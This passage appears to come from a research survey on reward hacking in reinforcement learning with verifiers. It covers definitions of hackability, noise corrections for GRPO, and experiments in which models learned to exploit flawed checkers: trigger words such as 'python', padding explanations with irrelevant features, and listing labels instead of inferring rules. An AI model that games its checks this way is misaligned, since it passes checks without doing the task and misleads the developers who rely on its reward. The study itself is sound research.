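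Skalse and colleagues see this symmetry as the main problem with the strictness of their definition. Training is unlikely to find a behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward, so such a behaviour usually matters less than one with high proxy reward and low true reward. They make an exception for simple behaviours that could appear early in training, and writing unsimplified fractions might well be one.

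An incomplete test suite makes the more worrying kind of error, which is to reward incorrect code. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) calls a proxy "overly optimistic" if it is never lower than the true reward. For rewards of 0 and 1, this means c ≤ R, where c is the true correctness and R is the reward from the tests. According to the paper, over-optimistic rewards account for most of the examples in a well-known list of reward hacking cases.

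Neither definition measures how common accepted errors are. Suppose training takes a model from 30% correct responses and 6% accepted errors to 35% correct and 60% accepted errors. J_R and J_C have both gone up, so this is not hacking under either definition, although 63% of the accepted responses are now wrong. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which describes an environment for studying reward hacking in RLVR, applies the term to single attempts instead, so that every accepted error is a hack. By that standard, the model hacks on 60% of its attempts after training. This description is more useful for deciding whether to trust an accepted program, but less informative about whether training did any harm, since the model has also become slightly more accurate.

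The definitions also don't measure how easy a harmful policy is to reach. Under them, a suite that accepts one wrong program no model would ever write is just as hackable as one that accepts a common mistake. One of two ways Skalse and colleagues suggest to soften their definition is to ignore pairs of policies whose true rewards differ by less than some margin. This doesn't help with a test suite, because replacing a policy that is correct 99% of the time and rejected otherwise with one that writes only wrong programs the suite accepts raises J_R by 0.01 and lowers J_C by 0.99.

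They also suggest counting how many pairs of policies the proxy puts in the wrong order. In the triangle of three programs, the three changes in probability between any two policies add up to zero, so in general two have the same sign and the third has the opposite sign. The proxy misorders the pair exactly when the accepted error's probability is the one that changes in the opposite direction. If we draw the policies uniformly at random, this happens a third of the time, by symmetry. But training doesn't draw policies uniformly, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a useful count would need assumptions about which policies training is likely to produce.

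In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) show how much a yes-or-no answer can leave out. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to explain the decisions of programs that allow or block an action. They could compute exactly which features of a case determined the decision, and so how accurate each explanation was. They then trained the model on several degraded versions of this accuracy reward. The theorem implies that all of these versions are hackable over stochastic policies, because none is trivial and none ranks explanations exactly as the true reward does.

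One proxy checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. It didn't penalize irrelevant features, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. The proxy reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Another proxy couldn't distinguish between three related features, but training on it still raised the true reward to 0.844, about as high as in one of the two runs trained on the exact reward.

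Arunkumar and colleagues also measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. This was 0.208 for the proxy that encouraged padding and 0.030 for the harmless one. It was highest, at 0.504, for a verifier that checked only the decision and not the reasons, yet training on that verifier lowered the true reward only slightly, to 0.714. That verifier soon gave nearly every response full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. The padding proxy did harm in all ten replication runs, but the amount varied, so the exact numbers may not hold in other settings.

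Neither definition depends on intent. The post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a common usage that doesn't depend on it either, in which hacking is a relation between a trained model, the reward it was trained on and an assumed true reward. On this usage, diagnosing reward hacking requires knowing how the model was trained as well as how it behaves.

Skalse and colleagues' definition is best defended as a standard meant only for the worst case. If a proxy is unhackable, raising it can never lower the true reward, whatever the training algorithm does. Because this guarantee is so strong, we can infer little about what will actually happen when a proxy fails to meet it, and Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A later summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, suggests that weaker conditions may be sufficient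 in practice. An incomplete test suite almost always fails the strict condition, so a developer who trains on one can't rely on the reward alone for safety. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if developers optimize a reward at all, they have to get that protection by restricting the policies or controlling the optimization.

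## What happens to training when verifier errors are random?

A verifier whose errors are purely random is not hackable, because its acceptance rate J_R and the true success rate J_C rise and fall together. Training on its outputs should therefore still favour correct answers. The noise might only slow training, or it might lower the model's final accuracy, and published results conflict on how much harm it does.

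### A verifier as a noisy channel

Cai and colleagues model the verifier as a noisy channel, like a telephone line that sometimes turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. The true correctness c goes in and the verdict R comes out. If the false-positive rate is ρ0 and the false-negative rate is ρ1, a wrong response earns ρ0 on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ1. One formula covers both cases:

E[R | c] = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) × c

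The expected verdict is a constant plus a multiple of c. The multiplier is Youden's index, Y, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Y is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often. Cai and colleagues assume that Y is positive.

They also assume that the two rates are the same for every prompt and response, and that nothing about a response except whether it is correct affects the verdict.

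### Two ways to correct for the noise

If we know both error rates, we can solve the formula for c. This gives the backward correction, which replaces each verdict with

(R − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

With ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.1, the denominator is 0.7. The corrected reward is 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, for an accepted response and −0.2 / 0.7, or about −0.29, for a rejected one. The verifier accepts a correct response 90% of the time, so the average reward for a correct response is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. It accepts a wrong response 20% of the time, so the average for a wrong response is 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. The corrected reward therefore equals c on average, although no individual reward is 0 or 1.

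This correction increases variance. The gap between the rewards for acceptance and rejection is 1/Y, so it grows as the verifier gets worse. If both error rates were 0.4, an accepted response would earn 3 and a rejected one −2, and a few verifier errors could dominate an update.

The forward correction changes the update instead of the reward, and it needs only ρ1. For each response, let g be the direction to move the model's parameters to make that response more likely. A basic policy-gradient update multiplies each sampled response's g by its reward and moves the parameters along the result. The average of g over the policy's own responses is zero because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1. The average of c × g is the direction in which J_C rises fastest.

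The forward correction multiplies g by ρ1 if the verifier accepts the response and by ρ1 − 1 if it rejects it. For a correct response, the average multiplier is

(1 − ρ1) × ρ1 + ρ1 × (ρ1 − 1) = 0

and for a wrong response it is

ρ0 × ρ1 + (1 − ρ0) × (ρ1 − 1) = −(1 − ρ0 − ρ1) = −Y

With the rates above, the multipliers are 0.1 and −0.9. They average 0 for correct responses and −0.7 for wrong ones, so correct responses contribute nothing to the expected update, which moves away from wrong responses. Since g averages to zero, this is the same as moving toward correct responses. The expected update is therefore Y times the ideal one, and ρ0 affects only its length.

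Under Cai and colleagues' assumptions, the raw verdict already moves the model in the right direction on average, although they present their corrections as a remedy for a biased gradient. The expected value of R × g is ρ0 times the average of g, plus Y times the average of c × g. The average of g is zero, so the bias shortens the expected step without changing its direction. The forward multiplier is R minus the constant 1 − ρ1, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected update, as Cai and colleagues note in an appendix. They argue that the constant still matters in practice, because training uses small batches and limits the size of each step. The length of the step also matters when training penalises drift from a reference model, because noise shrinks the reward's effect on the update but not the penalty's.

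### Why GRPO cancels the correction

The backward correction multiplies every verdict by one constant and adds another. When GRPO normalises the rewards, subtracting the group's mean removes the added constant, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the multiplier.

In the earlier group with 4 accepted responses out of 16, the scores were +1.73 and −0.58. With the corrected rewards of 1.14 and −0.29, the mean is 0.07 and the standard deviation 0.62, so the scores stay the same. The forward multipliers would cancel in the same way if used as rewards in GRPO.

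Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other responses in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. For the forward correction, they use the multipliers directly. In the same group, each accepted response gets +0.1 and each rejected one gets −0.9, so nearly all of the update comes from rejected responses. A group also contributes when the verifier rejects every response in it, whereas ordinary GRPO would ignore that group.

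### Estimating the false-negative rate by appeal

The forward correction needs an estimate of ρ1, and Cai and colleagues get one by letting some rejected answers appeal. A rule-based matcher checks every answer first. A small language model, TinyV, then rechecks a random 10% of the matcher's rejections. Dividing the number it overturns by 0.1 estimates how many correct answers the matcher rejected in total, and

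estimated ρ1 = estimated wrong rejections / (estimated wrong rejections + accepted answers)

Suppose a model gives 400 correct answers and 600 wrong ones, and the matcher accepts 380 of the correct answers and nothing else. TinyV rechecks 62 of the 620 rejections. If it overturns 2, that scales up to an estimated 20 wrong rejections among all 620, so the estimate of ρ1 is 20/400, or 5%, which matches the true rate. But one more or one fewer overturned answer would move the estimate by about 2.5 percentage points, so Cai and colleagues smooth the estimate over successive training steps.

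The method assumes that every answer the matcher accepts is correct and that TinyV makes no mistakes. If TinyV also accepted 5% of the 600 wrong answers, the estimated number of wrong rejections would rise from 20 to 50, and the estimated ρ1 would more than double, to 11.6%.

### What the corrections achieved

In their main tests with artificial noise, Cai and colleagues trained small models on mathematics problems with ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, which gives Y = 0.7. Both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training on clean rewards. Uncorrected noise also damaged abilities that the training didn't target. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after uncorrected training, but was about 74% after training with either correction.

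They also trained four models on a real matcher's verdicts, with no artificial noise. The figures are average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with one attempt per problem:

| Model | Before training | Matcher alone | Matcher with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
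| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction improved results by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points over the matcher alone. Accepting answers on appeal without the correction helped only one of the four models. With eight attempts per problem, the corrected version did slightly worse than the matcher alone for two of the models.

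These gains may not come from the noise correction. The forward correction also removes GRPO's group normalisation, and none of the comparisons removes the normalisation without correcting for noise. The choice of ρ1 also seems to matter little. The true rate was 0.2, and accuracy barely changed when Cai and colleagues gave the forward correction wrong values between 0.1 and 0.3. The backward correction was more sensitive to wrong values and did worse when they overestimated the noise.

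### Does noise change the speed or the outcome?

Rad and colleagues ask whether random verifier errors affect only how fast a model learns (the "rate") or also where learning ends (the "fate"). For a single prompt, let p be the probability the model answers wrongly. They assume the verifier accepts every wrong answer with the same probability, ρ0, and every correct answer with probability 1 − ρ1.

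After GRPO's normalisation, a correct answer's average score exceeds a wrong answer's by Y/σ(p), where σ(p) is the standard deviation of the verdicts. This gap drives the change in p. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer,

dp/dt = −η × (Y / σ(p)) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here t is training time and η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) arises because training has to sample both kinds of answer to compare them. The other arises because the model sets p through the log-odds of a wrong answer, and changing the log-odds moves p very little when p is near 0 or 1.

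Everything on the right-hand side except Y is positive, so the sign of Y determines whether p rises or falls. If Y is positive, p falls towards 0 and the model learns. If Y is 0, p has no tendency to change. If Y is negative, p rises towards 1 and the model loses whatever accuracy it had. A model that never gives a correct answer stays at p = 1 under any verifier, because training has no correct answers to reinforce.

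Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive Y changes how fast the model learns but not the eventual outcome. They estimate that a verifier with Y = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one. Their equation implies a much larger slowdown when the target is high accuracy. If we solve it for ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.1, starting from p = 0.5, learning initially runs at about 70% of the speed under a perfect verifier. Reaching a 1% chance of a wrong answer takes about 2.6 times as long, and reaching 0.1% takes about 7 times as long. The slowdown grows because the verifier keeps rejecting some correct answers even when almost no wrong ones are left. In the long run, p shrinks like 1/t when ρ1 is above zero and like 1/t² when it is zero.

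Noise can also change the model's final accuracy if training penalises drift from a reference model. The accuracy, p, then settles where the effect of the reward balances the effect of the penalty. Noise always weakens the effect of the reward, so p settles at a lower value.

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO, without a drift penalty. They ran each program against its tests and then flipped the verdict at random, independently for each response. The model solved about 13% of 594 held-out problems before training. After two passes through the data, the averages over five runs were:

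| Youden's index | ρ0 | ρ1 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction changes at Y = 0, as the equation predicts, but the collapse at Y = −0.1 is far more severe than one would expect from such a small index. Rad and colleagues think that responses may have grown longer as the model got worse. The training software gave a reward of 0 to any response over the length limit, even if it would have been correct, so longer responses would have pushed Y down further.

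The index doesn't fully determine how well training goes, because false positives did more harm than false negatives in the two runs with Y = 0.3. Rad and colleagues take this difference as support for their long-run rates, but those rates favour the run with no false negatives, which did worse. The equation's early behaviour explains the result better. When 87% of answers are wrong, the verdicts of a verifier that makes only false negatives vary much less than those of one that makes only false positives, so σ(p) is smaller and learning is about 2.3 times as fast. The advantage reverses once more than half of the answers are correct, but this model never came close to that point.

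Every noisy run was still behind the clean one when the experiment stopped after 1,410 steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether noisy training eventually catches up, and Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about what would happen with more steps.

### Why the experiments disagree

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and rewarded each response by the share of tests it passed. In their main experiment, they picked groups of 16 responses at random and reversed every test result in those groups. Late in training, the average reward on held-out problems was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 with 20% of groups reversed, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. With four runs per setting and 90 held-out problems, the 95% confidence interval for the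 0.6-point loss at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing every verdict in a group is an unusually mild kind of noise because it changes the sign of each response's score but not the size. If this happens with probability 0.2, each response's average score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its noise-free score, so the responses keep their ranking on average. If all 16 responses are wrong, the reversal makes the verifier accept all of them, and the group still gives GRPO no training signal.

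Flipping verdicts independently can create false signals in a group where all 16 responses are wrong. If the verifier flips each verdict with probability 0.1, there is an 81% chance that it accepts at least one of them. If it accepts exactly one, that response gets a score of +3.87. These errors favour no particular wrong response in the long run, but they make the updates much noisier. Plesner and colleagues found that individual flips did more harm than group flips at a noise rate of 10%. Reversing the verdicts for whole groups lowered Qwen3 8B's best reward from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing them for individual responses lowered it to 0.864. The 0.864 figure comes from only two runs.

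Their set-up also gave every response without a properly marked block of code a reward of −0.25, which the noise never changed. Before training, many responses reached the length limit before producing any code, so part of the improvement may come from learning to finish within it.

Gupta and Joshi describe two further studies with very different results. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed rewards by question instead of by individual response. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. El Mansouri and colleagues (2025) flipped individual rewards at random, which lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Their training omitted the usual limit on the size of each step. Restoring the limit in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6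 points, so some of the loss came from the training method.

| Study | Model and task | What the noise reversed | Youden's index | Noisy result | Clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Individual verdicts | 0.7 | 18.6% | 20.8% |
| Cai and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, trained on mathematics, tested on science questions | Individual verdicts | 0.7 | 43.9% | 73.9% |
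| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | 20% of groups | 0.6 | 0.884 | 0.890 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% of responses | 0.8 | 0.864 (best) | 0.900 (best) |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 30% of questions | 0.4 | Collapse | Not given |

Lv and colleagues' Qwen model came within 4 points of the clean result, though it should have suffered most if Youden's index determined the damage. The choice of model may explain part of this. Plesner and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when trained on incorrect rewards, so a good score from a Qwen model is weak evidence that it learned much from the noisy verdicts. Llama models did badly in two of the studies. But under Plesner and colleagues' milder noise, Llama-3.1-8B reached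 about the same peak as without noise, and it later lost much of its accuracy even on clean rewards, so its training may simply be less stable.

The training settings also differ. Cai and colleagues penalised drift from the reference model, while Rad and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues did not. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, this penalty turns a slowdown into a permanent loss. None of these experiments varies the unit of noise, the penalty and the model separately, so we can't say how much each contributes. Small losses under whole-group noise therefore don't give us reason to expect small losses from a verifier that errs on individual responses.

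### A test suite doesn't draw a fresh verdict

In most of these experiments, the noise is drawn anew on each attempt. A wrong program that passes by chance will probably fail the next time the model writes it, so over many attempts its average reward stays below a correct program's. By contrast, the deterministic tests in the median task accept Program A every time, so more training doesn't average out the error. Renaming the program's variables doesn't help, because the tests check only what the program does. Plesner and colleagues state that their noise doesn't represent persistent blind spots.

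One experiment by Cai and colleagues comes closer to a real test suite. They computed each flip from the text of the response, so that the same text always got the same verdict, and made false negatives more common for some answer formats than for others. Youden's index was 0.75 for the formats with fewer false negatives and 0.35 for the others, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts improvement. Instead, uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the two corrections, it rose to 31.2% and 31.9%. Even this noise is easier to train with than a test suite's errors, because changing one word in a response redraws whether its verdict is flipped.

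The assumption that all wrong answers share one acceptance rate fails for a test suite, so Youden's index can change as the model does. Suppose valid tests accept all 400 correct programs in a sample of 1,000, along with 60 of the 600 wrong ones. Youden's index is then 1 − 0.10 = 0.9, close to its maximum of 1. If training eliminates the 540 rejected programs but not the 60 accepted wrong ones, every remaining wrong program passes, so the false-positive rate rises to 100% and the index falls to 0.

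## What happens when the model can learn to trigger the errors?

A verifier's false-positive rate can be low even when some wrong responses pass every time. Suppose 30% of a model's responses to a prompt are correct, 69% are wrong and rejected, and 1% are wrong but always accepted. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, its false-positive rate is 1/70, or about 1.4%, and Youden's index is about 0.99. Random errors at this rate would give each wrong response an average reward of 0.014, but this verifier always gives the accepted wrong responses a reward of 1, the same as correct ones.

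If training removed the rejected responses and kept the ratio of correct responses to accepted errors the same, the model would end up correct 97% of the time. If training instead moved all the probability to the accepted errors, the model would never be correct. The acceptance rate would be 100% in both cases, and we can't tell from the initial error rates which outcome is more likely.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

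Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added known errors to a perfect verifier to see how each affected training. The task was arithmetic, with problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so the researchers could track true accuracy alongside the reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four responses per problem and never repeating a problem.

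Some of the errors were random. Others were systematic, meaning that they depended on what the response contained. The table shows how often each model then solved a new problem in one attempt:

| Verifier error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
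| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe three patterns. In a delay, accuracy lags behind the clean run but eventually gets close to it. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stops at a lower level. In a collapse, accuracy falls, in this case almost to zero. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays, while these systematic false positives caused plateaus or collapse. OLMo was still 13.5 points behind the clean run after training with random rejections, so "delay" is a generous description of that result.

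Some of the improvement over the untrained models may not come from better arithmetic. Untrained Qwen scored 53.3% at a lower sampling temperature, which makes its output less random. The plateau at 64.3% is only 11 points higher.

The plateau with approximate answers occurred because the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Most groups therefore gave no training signal, and training did little to make the models more exact.

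### Why one word stalls training and another ruins it

At the start of training, about one in five ordinary attempts was correct, while responses with a trigger word always passed. Both words therefore had a large advantage, but they came with different behaviour.

In the "Certainly" case, the model began with that word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. In the "python" case, it wrote Python-like code and made up the output, answering −33.054 instead of 79.637 for the sum above. Training reinforced the whole response, including the invented number.

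To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over the responses y that contain t

Here A*(y) is the score, relative to its group, that the response would get from a perfect verifier. If the earlier group of 16 responses had 4 correct ones, each correct response would score +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With the trigger in four responses, C(t) would be about +0.58 if two of them were correct and −0.58 if none were. A positive C(t) means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group.

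The researchers then tested many three-token phrases as triggers. They sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained model and kept phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They trained a separate model on each of the 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and on about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | Learned behaviour |
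|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeats the prompt |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Works through the sum, using the phrase |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Works through the sum without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Works through the sum, using the phrase |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rarer ones tended to disappear. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare. But the rare phrases appeared in about 5% of responses, so the experiment doesn't cover a 1% error like the one in the opening calculation. Conditional advantage is also hard to use as a warning, because computing it requires knowing which responses are correct.

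Collapse also depended on how reliably the trigger worked. When "python" got a wrong answer accepted only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with a clean verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses only true correctness, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.5 on average, while a correct answer still earns 1. A deterministic test suite is closer to the harmful case, in which the trigger always works.

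### When the lower error rate does worse

Egashira and colleagues also made the tolerance for approximate answers one-sided. If the right answer is 100 and the tolerance is 10%, the original verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110. A one-sided verifier might accept only 100 to 110. Its initial false-positive rate is lower, but it led to worse final accuracy, especially for OLMo.

The researchers suggest that the one-sided range pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. If a model's answers scatter around a target, the safest target is 100, the right answer, when the range is 90 to 110, but 105 when the range is 100 to 110. The verifier with the narrower range makes fewer errors, but it rewards the model for consistently aiming too high.

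A very high false-negative rate can do much less damage. In another experiment, the verifier rejected every correct answer that a language detector classified as English, at first nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the detector to misclassify its answers. Both then improved at the sums, though later than usual. A model can learn to avoid false negatives if some correct responses still pass, but if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject area, training has no correct answers to reinforce there.

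Using a perfect verifier once every 10 steps turned most of the plateaus into delays. With "python", training still collapsed at that frequency, and the researchers had to use the perfect verifier every second step to prevent it. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Nearly every response then passed the faulty verifier, so the models could learn only from the steps that used the perfect one.

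The broad pattern held over three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a shorter run with OLMo3-32B, but it didn't hold for every starting model, so a verifier's errors alone don't determine what training will do. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. Accepting approximate answers, which caused only a plateau in the two base models, made this model collapse at every tolerance tested except the tightest, 0.01%.

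### An oracle for every response

A trigger can be a habit as well as a word. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, it was padding with irrelevant features. Each case had ten features with a few possible values each, giving 124,416 cases in total. The researchers computed the decision in every case and used the results to find each smallest set of features that settles a decision whatever values the other features take. The true reward penalises irrelevant features as well as missing ones.

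They scored every training response with both the faulty verifier and this exact oracle. One explanation from late in the run cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and scored 1.00 with the verifier but 0.55 with the oracle. The average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 over the run, but explanations became slightly shorter, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the padding.

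A second verifier left out the penalty for irrelevant features in a different way, by checking only how much of a smallest sufficient set the explanation covered. This also encouraged padding, and the average score it gave reached 0.974 while the true reward was 0.692.

Random errors did about as much harm in this experiment as errors the model could learn to trigger. A verifier that misread each feature with 15% probability left the true reward at 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs, close to the 0.667 and 0.639 after training on the first padding verifier. The noise was heavy, with at least one feature misread in about 80% of explanations. But the noisy verifier scored the model below its true reward, so a developer watching the reward would have underestimated the model instead of overestimating it.

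Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment ten times with different software, two models and various settings. True reward was between 0.017 and 0.096 lower than with training on the exact reward, a much smaller loss than the average of 0.218 in the original runs. The loss was more than two standard errors above zero in seven of the ten repeats. In every repeat, the verifier's reward was higher than the true reward, by between 0.14 and 0.31.

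The researchers had also fitted a formula that uses selection error and the share of training steps with a usable signal to predict damage. In the original runs, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage per unit as those that scored too low. The repeats gave a ratio of 3.2, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, and the formula's original coefficients did not hold. The formula is therefore better for ranking risky verifiers than for predicting the size of a loss.

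### Do errors cluster within a group?

The responses in a GRPO group come from the same model and answer the same prompt, so they may well share a format that the verifier misjudges. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight mathematics answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a correlation of 0.530 between verifier errors in the same group (95% confidence interval 0.500 to 0.560). By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight responses with that correlation carry as much information about verifier errors as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530), or about 1.7, independent responses.

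The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.469 for fractions and 0.685 for square roots.

This doesn't show that, for a given prompt, one error in a group makes another more likely. Suppose the verifier misjudges 60% of responses to half the prompts and none to the other half, and errors are independent given the prompt. Errors in the same group would still have a correlation of 0.43 over all groups. Xin acknowledges that shared prompt difficulty could explain part of the result. It is also unclear how the measurement can separate a verifier's mistakes from wrong answers, because Xin calculated the correlation from rule-based verdicts and answer keys, without using the human labels collected for another part of the study.

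Clustering could help or harm training. If a matcher wrongly rejects all eight correct answers, GRPO gets no signal from the group, so it reinforces nothing false. If the matcher rejects only the answers in one format, training moves the model toward the other formats. Xin did not train a model, so the study can't show which effect matters more.

### From trigger words to test suites

Zhang (2026) tested incomplete suites more directly in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. MBPP is a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version adds roughly a hundred tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks, rewarding it for passing the original tests in five runs and the added tests in five others.

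After 400 steps, training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On held-out tasks scored with the extra tests, models trained with the original tests were only 0.20 points behind the other models, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The weak tests therefore inflated the reward without causing a detectable plateau or collapse.

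One likely reason is that "python" gets accepted on every sum, whereas a bug that passes one task's tests usually won't pass another's. But some tricks also work across tasks with program-based checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Helff and colleagues (2026) in which models had to infer a logical rule from examples, but the checker tested only the labels that the rule produced. The models learned to list labels instead of finding rules, and from about step 250 the true reward stalled while the checker's reward kept rising. Program B's lookup table could work the same way on any coding task whose prompt reveals all the tests.

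So the arithmetic experiments are better evidence about suites with a reusable loophole than about suites with scattered gaps. They don't show how often real suites have such a loophole, and Zhang's result doesn't rule out damage in longer training or with larger models. Gupta and Joshi report that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used Qwen, and that the trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. They also report that none of the studies trained on agentic verification, such as checking changes to a whole software project.

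Small models may also miss loopholes that stronger ones would find. In Arunkumar and colleagues' repeats, training on the padding verifier lowered Phi-3.5-mini's true reward by only 0.017 when the model started out weak, but by 0.087 after more initial fine-tuning.

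## Does training amplify accepted errors or inherit them from the base model?

Training can reinforce an accepted error only if the model sometimes writes it, so the errors start with the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) and training changes how common they are. If the hacked share on a prompt is 10% both before and after training, the model has inherited its errors, whereas a higher share afterwards means training has amplified them.

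### The case for inheritance

The standard penalty for drift from the reference model, which is usually the base model, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's responses, where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to response y. For one prompt, training then tries to maximise

J_R − β × KL

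where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose we hold the total probability of acceptance at some level. Every accepted response earns the same reward, so J_R doesn't depend on which of them the model writes, and the best policy is the one with the smallest penalty. That policy keeps the accepted responses in their original proportions, because changing the proportions would increase the penalty without earning any reward. The same goes for the rejected responses. This is true at every level of acceptance, including the best one, and the full solution is

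π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies correct responses and accepted errors by the same factor, so the hacked share on each prompt stays exactly where it was. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this known result as a baseline and measure how far real training departs from it.

The table applies the formula to two prompts. For each prompt, 1% of the base model's responses are accepted errors, and the verifier accepts every correct response.

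| | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier prompt, base model | 9% | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| Easier prompt, β = 0.2 | 84.9% | 9.4% | 5.7% | 10% |
| Easier prompt, β near 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Harder prompt, base model | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 91% |
| Harder prompt, β = 0.2 | 5.7% | 56.6% | 37.7% | 91% |
| Harder prompt, β near 0 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0% | 91% |

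The false-positive rate is about 1% on both prompts, but the trained model is wrong 10% of the time on one and 91% of the time on the other. The difference comes entirely from how often the base model was right.

Correctness still rises on both prompts, from 9% to 90% and from 0.1% to 9.1%. The factor e^(1/β) / Z is never less than 1, so no accepted response becomes less likely on any prompt. If the tests are valid, correctness can't fall at this optimum, so a training run in which it falls must have departed from the optimum.

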